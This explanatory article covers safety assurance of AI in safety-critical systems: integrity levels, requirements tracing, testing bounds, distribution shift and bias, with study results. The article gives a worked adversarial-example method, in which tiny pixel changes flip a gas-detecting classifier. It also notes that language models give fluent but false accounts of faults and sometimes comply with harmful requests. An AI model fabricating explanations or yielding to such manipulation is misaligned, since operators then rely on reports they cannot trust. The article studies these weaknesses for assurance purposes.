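# Sociotechnical Safety Assurance of AI in Safety-Critical Systems

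## What is safety assurance, and what does it assume about equipment?

Safety assurance means showing with evidence that a system is acceptably safe to use. Engineers do this for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment, such as railway signals, flight controls, chemical plants and some medical devices. In many of these industries, a product cannot go on the market without such evidence, and the authorities can order a plant to stop. The established methods were developed for deterministic equipment, which gives the same specified output for the same input and state and does not change unless someone changes it. Relays fit this description, as do conventional computer programs, at least in principle.

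In a hall that houses a gas turbine, methane may leak from the fuel line. Detectors on the walls measure the gas, and a controller compares their readings with a limit. If a reading exceeds the limit, the controller closes the fuel valves and raises an alarm in the control room. Engineers can specify in great detail what such equipment must do. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives sample figures. The alarm limit in a turbine may be at most 15% of the lower explosive limit, the thinnest mixture of gas and air that will burn. An infrared detector should respond within 5 seconds, and the alarm should reach the operator's screen within 2 seconds of the gas crossing the limit.

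A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard is a cloud of flammable gas in the hall. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the main standards in this field, uses the word more broadly for any potential source of harm, so the methane in the pipe is already a hazard by its definition. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Some risk always remains, so an authority, a company or society at large has to decide how much to accept.

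Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against what its users need. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, phrases these as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" A system can pass one check and fail the other. A technician who times the fuel valve to check that it closes as fast as the specification requires is doing verification. Validation would involve checking whether closing the valve at that gas level would prevent an explosion in this hall, with this ventilation.

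Checking a system is meant to provide assurance, which means grounds for justified confidence that a claim about the system, such as that it is safe, is true. Assurance does not guarantee that the claim is true. Some of the grounds come from the procedures and reviews people used in building the system, and some from tests on the finished product. Dstl also advises engineers to look for evidence against the claim, and suspects that those who find none have not looked hard enough.

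### IEC 61508 and the integrity levels

Until the 1980s, shutdown systems used electromechanical relays for their logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers doubted that they should use them. Software was less transparent than wiring, its faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, and people could change it too easily. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, came out of the industry's effort to use the new technology safely. Standards for process plants, cars and railways build on it. The 2010 edition was still current in July 2026, according to Lundteigen. The standard divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, from first concept to decommissioning, and sets requirements for each.

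The standard separates failures by their cause. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation such as corrosion or fatigue. Engineers cannot predict when a given detector will fail this way, but they can estimate a failure rate because failures across many detectors follow a statistical distribution. A systematic failure comes from a fault already present in the specification, the software, the installation or a procedure, and it recurs under the same conditions until somebody removes the fault. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a smoke detector in the wrong place, which may never detect smoke although nothing in it is broken. A methane detector near the floor would have much the same problem, since methane rises, and putting two more beside it would not help.

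According to an overview of the standard by IEC (2022), designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random failures, and turned their attention to systematic ones as complex systems became more common. The overview cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, of 34 incidents involving control systems. The investigators traced 44% of them to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, 20% to changes after commissioning, and 15% to operation and maintenance. Specification is by far the largest category, but each incident accounts for about three percentage points, so the order of the smaller categories means little.

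Engineers use the risk analysis to set a safety integrity level (SIL) for each safety function, such as "detect gas above the limit and close the fuel valves". The SIL is one of four grades for how reliably the function must work.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use, or at least one demand a year) | Probability of failure on demand (less than one demand a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
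| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

A function in continuous use fails dangerously about once in eleven years at the weak end of SIL 1 and about once in eleven thousand years at the weak end of SIL 4. The right-hand column applies to the gas shutdown because it sits idle most of the time. A failure probability of 0.005, for instance, is in the SIL 2 band and means one failure in 200 demands. If the hall would otherwise have one dangerous leak a year, the function cuts that to one in 200 years.

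For a single device the arithmetic is short. Suppose that hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate of λ per hour and that technicians test the device every τ hours. A fault then lies undiscovered for half the interval on average, and the average probability of failure on demand is λτ/2. Lundteigen works through a whole function with three sensors, of which two must agree, one controller, and two valves, either of which is enough. With yearly tests and her sample failure rates the total comes to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band. She then allows for common causes, which disable several devices together, as when both valves have the same undersized actuator. She assumes that these account for 5% of the sensor failures and 10% of the valve failures. The total triples, to about 2.2 × 10⁻³, and the function drops to SIL 2. (The chapter puts both results in SIL 2, but by its own table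 the first belongs a grade higher.)

Calculations like this capture systematic faults only in part. IEC 61508 also prescribes development practices to guard against these faults, and the practices become more demanding at each higher level. For example, the standard makes no recommendation about automated analysis of error-prone language features at SIL 1 and 2, but strongly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4, where a developer who leaves it out must explain why. A SIL 3 grade for software therefore usually rests on the developers having followed the practices that a committee thought fit for that grade, rather than on a measured rate of less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

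### DO-178C and the tracing of requirements

DO-178C is the aviation industry's guidance for software on commercial aircraft. A joint committee of two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, finished it in 2011, updating a 1992 version. The American regulator's circular, FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes following DO-178C as an acceptable way to comply, though not the only one. In practice it is the usual way. Software gets a level from A to E based on the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A has the most rigorous objectives, and level E has none.

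The developers link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that exercise it, and they link the code back to the requirements. If the turbine hall's controller were part of an aircraft, an assessor could start from "close the fuel valves when two detectors read high", find the lines of code that implement it, and then find the tests of those lines and their results. The assessor could also find requirements with no test, which are gaps in the evidence, and code with no requirement, which may do something nobody intended.

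To find such code, developers measure which parts of the program the requirements-based tests have actually run. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, a NASA paper from 2012, explains how the demand rises with the level. Suppose that the controller closes the valves if detectors 1 and 2 both read high, or if someone presses the emergency button. At level C the tests must run every statement in the program, and a single test that triggers the shutdown could do that here. At level B every decision must also have come out both ways, which takes two tests. Level A calls for modified condition/decision coverage: the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough:

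- both detectors high, button not pressed: shutdown;
- only detector 1 high: no shutdown;
- only detector 2 high: no shutdown;
- only detector 2 high, button pressed: shutdown.

Testing every combination would take eight tests, or more than a million with twenty conditions. The committee that introduced the rule chose it as a compromise because testing every combination was impractical.

DO-178C does not specify what would be safe. The committee assumed that a separate safety process had already supplied a complete set of requirements, including everything that safety depends on. In Holloway's reconstruction of the reasoning, software that meets such a set of requirements is safe, but he adds that meeting requirements does not guarantee safety in general. He also thought the evidence for the earlier version was "quite strong", since nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident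 to a software error, though he was writing before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. But he found it hard to tell why the guidance worked, because it included so little of its rationale.

### The form of a safety case

In a safety case, the rationale is written out. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, a NASA report for the FAA, adapt a common definition from a British defence standard. They define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. They omit the standard's adjectives "compelling, comprehensible and valid", sensibly, because a bad safety case is still a safety case. "Assurance case" is the general term, which also covers claims about other properties, such as security. A very small safety case for the turbine hall might run as follows.

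- Claim: the gas shutdown keeps the risk of an explosion in this hall acceptably low during normal operation.
- Argument: the hazard analysis has identified the credible leaks; the shutdown responds to each of them in time; it does so with the reliability of SIL 2, and the risk that remains is below the company's limit.
- Evidence: the records of the hazard analysis, the failure calculation, the test results for the software and valves, and an inspection report on where the detectors hang.
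- Assumptions: dangerous leaks occur no more than once a year, technicians test every device yearly, and the ventilation stays as it was when the analysts studied it.

Assumptions and context are easy to leave out because the writer takes them for granted. Holloway's example is the claim that better helmets will reduce concussions in football, which makes sense in Edinburgh, Indiana, but not in Edinburgh, Scotland, where football means soccer. An argument can also be weak in the step from evidence to claim, which Holloway and Graydon call the warrant. For example, it may not explain why a calculation from a manufacturer's failure rates applies to this hall. Lundteigen points out that such rates exclude systematic faults, since the manufacturer cannot know how customers will install and use the device. A reader can raise that objection more easily against a written argument than against a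 certificate.

### Five shared assumptions

IEC 61508, DO-178C and the usual kind of safety case depend on much the same beliefs about the equipment and the people around it.

1. Engineers can specify the behaviour in full. The specification for the shutdown has to cover start-up, maintenance, loss of power and invalid signals as well as gas. DO-178C depends on this most openly, and the British incident study suggests that engineers often fall short of it even with conventional control systems.
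2. Each requirement traces to an identifiable part of the design. If the valves close late, somebody can find the lines of code or the actuator responsible and mend them.
3. Tests generalise to untested cases. Nobody tests a detector at every concentration of gas. A few points will do if its response is smooth between them, and one test of a path through the code will do if the program treats all inputs on that path alike.
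4. The item stays fixed after approval. Changing an alarm limit can send the engineers back to the hazard analysis, and an upgrade can make years of field data worthless. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from the certification company Exida that a device needs 30 million operating hours, in at least ten applications, to count as proven in use. A thousand units would take 3.4 years to collect them.
5. People follow the procedures. The τ in λτ/2 is in effect a promise from the maintenance department. If technicians test a device every two years instead of every year, its probability of failure on demand doubles, with no change in the device.

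For a gas detector all five are roughly true, and where they are not, engineers have some means of noticing.

The older practice did take people into account. An article in the ILO Encyclopaedia, written when IEC 61508 was still a proposal, lists wrong data entry by operators and poor interface design among the systematic faults. Lundteigen treats human and organisational factors as the foundation of technical safety, and the standards she describes include rules on competence, training and responsibility. Companies also had safety management systems, their standing arrangements for assigning responsibility, reporting incidents and auditing what people do, and human factors specialists studied workload, alarms and control room layout. But this work usually went into separate documents. An assessor could read in one file that the shutdown met SIL 2, and in another that the control room had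 more alarms than its staff could answer, without either author having considered how the second finding affected the first.

Artificial intelligence introduces learned components, parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In the turbine hall, one might be an infrared camera with a model that recognises escaping gas. Its developers supply examples instead of writing a rule for what a leak looks like, so Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI at all, because the standard calls for properties that are difficult to achieve with AI, including a correct specification and predictable behaviour.

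The hall is also a sociotechnical system, meaning one made up of people, technology and organisation that affect each other. Analysts who use the HTO (human, technology and organisation) approach give equal attention to all three and to their interactions. Suppose a detector near an exhaust gives false alarms. The operators get used to overriding it, and a short-staffed manager puts off moving it. Then gas leaks one night while the override is on. An engineer who took down the detector and tested it the next morning would find it in working order.

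## Why is the behaviour of a learned model hard to assure?

The infrared camera in the turbine hall classifies each picture as "gas" or "no gas". It does this using perhaps millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs agree with the labels on the example pictures. Engineers tend to call such a component unpredictable, a word that covers several separate problems. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

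### Specification, tracing and coverage

If somebody could state the right output for every possible picture, the developers could probably program that rule instead of using a learned component. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, makes this point. The requirement for the camera might only be "recognise escaping methane", so the labelled pictures are in effect the rest of the specification, including whatever they have in common by accident. Adelard gives the example of a model that should find abnormalities in X-ray images but learns to recognise the name of the hospital that most of the abnormal ones came from. Similarly, if the camera's developers filmed all their leaks in one test rig, the model might learn to recognise the rig instead of the methane.

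Nor does the short requirement settle the odd cases, such as methane behind a plume of steam. Whoever labels the pictures settles them one at a time. And no trained model is likely to satisfy "detect every leak", so the requirement has to give a tolerable rate of misses and false alarms over a stated range of conditions. (An average rate can hide much higher rates for some conditions or groups of people, which is how model bias gets past a test.)

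The tracing that DO-178C calls for is also difficult with a learned model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits any attempt to trace a requirement to them. This matters most when the model fails. If the camera misses a leak, the developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They add pictures of similar leaks and train the network again, which shifts weights throughout it and can change the output for pictures that it used to classify correctly. Adelard regards predicting those side effects as infeasible for all but the simplest models.

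Measuring coverage does not help much either. Different tests of the shutdown controller run different code, but the program that runs a network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture. One picture of an empty hall exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. A well-trained network and one with random weights would get the same score.

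### Unpredictable but seldom random

A learned model can be hard to assure even when its outputs are repeatable, although people often blame randomness. Developers normally freeze the weights after training, and from then on most networks give the same output for the same input. Adelard states this of AI components generally, which is too broad, since language models usually draw their outputs at random from a set of likely ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues go further and call the outputs "neither random nor unpredictable", because they follow the statistics of the training data. That is fair for averages, but nobody has specified the output for each input. An engineer may know that an image-recognition model gets 97 pictures in 100 right and still have no idea which three it will get wrong.

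In IEC 61508 terms, a missed leak is a systematic failure, because the same image will produce the same miss again. Chance only affects what appears in front of the camera. Adelard agrees in principle that such failures are systematic, but finds it more practical to treat them as random because nobody can predict which inputs will cause them.

Redundancy helps less with a learned model than with hardware. Two copies of one network that receive the same image always fail together, whereas two detectors seldom corrode at the same time. Developers can add some variety by training the second copy on the same data in a different order, but Adelard calls the effect unpredictable.

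When a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour changes without anyone deciding to change it. Adelard judges it infeasible, in most cases, to show that every possible change is safe.

### Small changes in the input

Networks need not respond as smoothly as a gas detector does. In a simplified example, the camera has 76,800 pixels. It multiplies the brightness of each, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products, and outputs "gas" if the total is above zero. For one leak, the total is 3. Suppose every pixel then changes by 0.005, too little for anyone to notice, with pixels getting darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. The total falls by 76,800 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 3.84, and the output flips to "no gas". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.014.

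A real network stacks many such sums and can have the same weakness. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, see them as a symptom of the way perception systems work backwards from an effect (the image) to its cause (the object). A test with random noise can miss the problem because the noise does not push every pixel in the worst direction. Ordinary dust and vibration do not either, so it is harder to say how often the problem arises without an attacker.

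People make small changes to the text they give a model, and these can matter a good deal. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a trial of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 patient scenarios, and the researchers ran each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Under some conditions, a relative or friend played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the advice far more likely to shift, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6). However, a relative's opinion carries some information, and a nurse might also give it some weight.

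The trial's other main result, which is harder to excuse, is that the service recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. It handled strokes correctly but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours. Testing the service only on strokes would not have revealed this problem.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Research on skin cancer provides a good early record of its effects and of how easily people can misread them. *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms* (Tschandl, Codella and colleagues, 2019) compared 511 human readers from 63 countries with 139 algorithms from 77 laboratories. The laboratories received 10,015 training images of pigmented skin lesions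 in advance. Each reader diagnosed random batches of 30 images from a test set of 1,511, choosing among seven categories of disease. The 27 experts with more than ten years' experience averaged 18.8 correct diagnoses out of 30, compared with 25.4 for the three best algorithms.

The algorithms' lead over the experts shrank from 11.4% to 3.6% on images from sources that had supplied no training data. (These percentages must be calculated differently from the lead of 6.6 in 30, which is 22%.) Tschandl and colleagues listed worse performance on unfamiliar images as a possible limitation of the algorithms.

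A smaller lead need not mean that the algorithms did worse. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) reports the algorithms' own scores from the same competition. Most entries were less accurate on the 316 outside images, which came from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, but the top entries were more accurate on them. The winner's balanced accuracy (its average success rate across the seven categories) was 87.5% on images from the training sources and 92.5% on the others. So the experts probably improved even more on the outside images, which may have been easier. The more useful result for assurance is that entries with similar overall scores differed widely in how well they handled images from new sources, so a buyer could not have used the overall score to tell them apart.

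*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) found that the best algorithm scored 82.0% on images from the earlier benchmark and 58.8% on images from Barcelona, chosen to resemble everyday clinical work. Some of the training images also came from Barcelona, so a new source cannot explain the drop. The test also included diseases absent from the training data, which the algorithms were supposed to label as unfamiliar. They did so for 6% of those images, while experts got 26% right. The 25 best algorithms classified 47% of these images as malignant, which in a clinic would have led to many needless biopsies.

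The pictures that matter are rare in real recordings from the turbine hall. Few show leaks, and even fewer show leaks when the lens is damaged or the hall is full of smoke. Adelard suggests that developers may over-represent leaks in the training data so that the model detects every type. Leaks are then more common in the data than in the hall, and the developers have to justify the difference.

### How much testing would be enough?

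Running a component and counting its failures can take impractically long to show that it is safe enough. Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability is 0.05, which gives λn ≈ 3 and a bound of about 3/n. Showing a rate of at most one failure in 10 million hours, the highest rate SIL 3 allows, therefore takes about 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 3,400 years for one unit. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47 million hours.

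A function that acts only on demand needs less evidence. Detecting about 300 leaks without a miss would support a failure probability of at most 1 in 100, the highest that SIL 2 allows, and engineers could stage 300 leaks in a test rig. They would then have to convince an assessor that the staged leaks resemble real ones, because the bound holds only for the mix of conditions tested.

A change of setting can alter that mix. Suppose the camera misses one leak in 1,000 in clear air and one in 10 in steam. In a hall that has steam 0.1% of the time, it misses about 1.1 leaks in 1,000, which is in the SIL 2 band. In a hall that has steam 20% of the time, it misses about 21 in 1,000, which is in the SIL 1 band, even though the model's weights are the same. The first hall can also become steamier over the years.

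Updating the model weakens the test evidence even more, because the earlier hours were collected on the version it replaces. With conventional software, engineers work out which parts a change can affect and concentrate their retesting there. Adelard considers this particularly hard for a trained model, since even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result. Any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process is therefore likely to require complete revalidation. If 1,000 units of a component run continuously and receive a new model every three months, each version collects about 2.2 million hours before the count restarts from zero. Even without a single failure, the bound on the failure rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1.

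### Is conventional software any easier?

The formula applies equally to neural networks and ordinary controllers, so one can object that critics hold AI to a standard that no complex program meets. A program with just two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. Conventional software graded SIL 3 usually has no measured failure rate either.

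Written rules can also be wrong. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares two chatbots with Britain's rule-based NHS 111 online symptom checker. Of five emergencies, the checker missed one, acute angle-closure glaucoma, which can cause blindness, though it did recommend a call with a nurse. Both chatbots directed that patient to the emergency department. Five cases are too few to show much about error rates, but a deterministic rule with a gap will fail every such patient in the same way.

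The objection is right about testing alone but weaker about assurance, because engineers also read the code of conventional software. They find the boundary values, such as an alarm limit, test on either side of them, and use the structure of the code to argue that the software behaves as expected in between. Adelard explains that both steps can fail for AI because engineers may be unable to identify the boundaries, and defects have been found far from them.

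Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on assurance. In the dependability perspective, the people who assure a critical system need a near-complete understanding of how it works. Nobody has that for a large network, so they would put a simpler, assured guard around it (a kind of runtime monitor). In the trustworthiness perspective, they can have some confidence in the network itself if its developers have analysed, tested or restricted it enough. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards the first perspective but see a continuum between the two.

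The difference between learned models and conventional programs seems better described as a continuum. Formal methods can already prove mathematically that small networks have certain properties, while a conventional program with a million lines and no surviving documentation may be as opaque in practice as a network. But safety engineers have long preferred short, restricted programs for functions like the gas shutdown, and a learned component is harder to assure than those.

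### The aviation committees' gap analysis

Two standards committees, SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, have worked together on AI in aviation since 2019. Their statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviews the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems to determine whether they are compatible with the usual way of developing a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the committees' conclusion that the traditional methods do not provide enough confidence on their own. The committees later summarised the gap as three contrasts in a presentation of the draft standard that followed, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

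| Conventional item | Learned component |
|---|---|
| Engineers work from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models | Data drives the engineering |
| People design it so that other people can understand and audit it | People cannot directly understand the design |
| Source code traces to functional requirements | The low-level design does not trace directly to functional needs |

The statement also raises concerns about whether the training data are complete, correct and representative, about unintended behaviour, and about outputs that neither designers nor users can explain. Another concern is how a learned component fits in with the conventional systems around it. Lundteigen's calculation for the gas shutdown combines failure probabilities for sensors, controller and valves. If the camera replaced the sensors, the calculation would need the camera's probability of failure on demand.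 An accuracy of 97% on the test images is not that probability, because it depends on which images were in the test and counts false alarms together with misses.

The committees hold that a deployed model is software, which is either correct and qualified or neither. Yet in the same presentation they equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. The two positions are compatible only if "correct" means "within an agreed error rate", a looser sense than most programmers would use. Even then, the committees cautiously limited the first issue of the draft to frozen models trained on labelled data, excluded the two most critical software levels, and left human factors to separate work.

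### Language models as components

A language model continues a text by calculating a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers build in this randomness deliberately, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies. Turning it off makes the output more repeatable but no easier to predict for a new question.

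Sampling complicates testing because a model that answers a question safely once may answer it unsafely the next time. If a model gives safe advice 98 times in 100, ten repetitions will all be safe 82% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites evidence that models often alternate between refusing and obeying the same harmful request. But it finds that earlier studies mostly describe this variation and can't be used to estimate a failure rate under sustained use, which safety engineers need.

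*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 150 questions about breathing problems in July 2026, asking each question twice in separate conversations some days apart. The clinical content of the two answers was consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. On the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT recommended too little urgency in 8% of cases, Gemini in 16% and Grok in 22%.

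Xiao and colleagues could not tell how much of the inconsistency came from sampling. A provider can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety settings behind the same web page, and users may not notice. This matters more for a safety case, because a plant operator might keep relying on evidence about a component that its supplier had already replaced.

Language models are also general-purpose, so their developers do not know where people will use them and cannot anticipate the particular hazards, a difficulty that Bloomfield and Rushby stress. They also argue that such models have no model of the world and are "therefore completely unpredictable". That was a strong claim in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with consistency of 85% to 94%. A third difficulty is that the models' outputs are fluent whether or not they are true, so an operator who asks why the gas alarm went off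 may get a plausible account of a fault that never happened.

According to CISA, language models in industrial plants typically work in the business systems, while other kinds of machine learning work closer to the machinery. CISA and its partner agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. Research on using language models for direct control gives little reason yet to disagree. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review, finds that most experiments have used simulations or small hardware, with minimal industrial testing. Researchers have also usually checked hard limits afterwards instead of building them into the design.

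Some results are better than that suggests. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes a compact model that proposes control actions for a nuclear reactor. The average error in power fell from 10.05% to 0.61%, and 97.4% of attempts ended within 5% of the target, which leaves about one in 38 outside that range. A deviation of more than 5% is not necessarily dangerous, and severe failures disappeared within the range of conditions sampled. By the 3/n rule, though, a clean record over 1,000 manoeuvres would be compatible with three severe failures in every 1,000, and that record would apply only to manoeuvres like those sampled.

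## When does bias in a model become a safety hazard?

Some turbine halls have systems that put out fires by flooding the space with carbon dioxide, which can suffocate anyone still inside. Suppose a camera watches the hall, and the controller releases the gas only if a model detects nobody in the images. The model is good at detecting regular staff, who wear orange overalls, but often misses contractors, who wear dark ones. This is model bias, a systematic error that makes a model perform worse for some groups of people or some conditions than for others. The same bias would do much less harm if the company used the model to decide how many lunches to order, but in the fire system it could kill contractors. Bias becomes a safety hazard when the errors it adds can lead to harm and nothing else in the system reliably catches them.

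### How bias gets in

The training pictures may include few contractors, so mistakes about them hardly affect the score used to train the model. Or the people who label the pictures may overlook a dark figure behind a pipe and mark the hall as empty. The model then learns to overlook such figures too, and if the same people label the test pictures, each miss will count as a correct answer.

The developers might also skip the labelling and use the door-badge records to determine when someone was in the hall. The badge record is then a proxy target, an available quantity used in place of the one that matters. If contractors come in on an escort's badge, they will be missing from the records and counted as outside.

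The sensor can also be at fault. If the camera records almost no contrast between dark overalls and a dim corner, more training can't restore the missing information. Finally, the model scores each picture and reports a person if the score is above a threshold. If pictures of contractors tend to score lower, the model will miss more contractors at a threshold that suits the staff.

### Nothing has broken, and the average is fine

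Engineers often look for hazards with failure modes and effects analysis, in which they ask how each part could fail and what would follow. For the camera, they would list a dirty lens, a cut cable and a frozen processor. A model that works as trained, on working hardware, has not failed in any of these ways. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, stresses that accidents can happen when no component has failed. Under IEC 61508, omitting a miss rate for contractors from the specification is a systematic fault, but engineers will find it only if they think to ask about contractors.

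Test results may not lead anyone to ask the question either. Suppose that regular staff make up 95% of the cases in which someone is in the hall, and the model misses 1% of them. Contractors make up the other 5%, and the model misses 10% of them. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%, which meets a requirement of at most 2%, even though contractors account for about a third of the misses.

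In a random test of 1,000 cases, about 50 would involve contractors. The model would miss about five of those and nine or ten of the rest. Unless somebody sorts the misses by group, they look like 14 or 15 scattered errors. A random test with ten times as many cases would only make the pass more certain, because the overall rate is below 2%.

Sorting the misses helps, but 50 cases are too few to show that the model is safe for contractors. Even with no misses among them, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for contractors is the p that solves (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, or about 5.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% takes 149 contractor cases without a miss, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. A random test would need almost 3,000 cases to include that many contractors, so the testers would do better to seek contractors out. They should also plan for more than 149, because a model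 that misses only 1% of contractors has just a 22% chance of having no misses in 149 cases.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that predicted a poor proxy target. American hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

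The algorithm predicted medical costs without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so a test of them would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and strained relations with doctors as likely reasons. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

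The researchers then simulated a selection in which sicker Black patients replaced healthier White ones until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. That result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict. When the team trained new models, changing only the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

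Review by doctors did little to change the share of Black patients in the programme. The share was 19.2%, and it would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The study measured differences in illness among patients with the same score, not injuries or deaths among those the programme passed over. Still, the Black patients in these comparisons had more severe hypertension and diabetes, both of which can kill. Kroll and colleagues treat the case as a failure to perceive a risk, because the developers were concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of target concealed it.

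The European Union's AI Act requires examining the data behind high-risk systems for biases likely to affect health and safety. Waller quotes the wording in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a presentation for the EU's aviation safety agency, which has proposed its own objective on unfair bias. However, checking the data alone might not have helped here, because the cost records were accurate and the mistake was to treat them as a measure of need.

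### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Devices that don't use machine learning can also be biased. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines two wavelengths of light through it, and estimates blood oxygen saturation from how much of each the finger absorbs. It is conventional equipment, but manufacturers derive the curve that converts absorption into saturation from measurements on volunteers. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* cites specialists who date the first reports of problems with darker skin to nearly 40 years ago.

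*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients on oxygen. One cohort had 1,609 patients at the University of Michigan, of whom 276 were Black, and the other had 8,392, of whom 1,050 were Black (Physician's Weekly, 2021). The researchers looked for patients with a reassuring oximeter reading of 92% to 96% whose blood showed a saturation below 88%. In Michigan, this happened in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% from White patients (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020). In the second cohort, which covered several hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%.

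*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, found a similar pattern on general wards. It also tested the obvious workaround of checking the oximeter once against a blood sample and trusting it afterwards. It found that a good match was a less reliable sign that later readings would be accurate for Black patients than for White patients.

These studies used race as a substitute for skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with an instrument in 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They tested five models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to people with covid-19 at home. At the same true saturation, readings were on average only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for dark skin than for light skin. But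 the NHS told people to seek help at a reading of 94% or less. When the true saturation was 92% or less, readings were above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the oximeter model.

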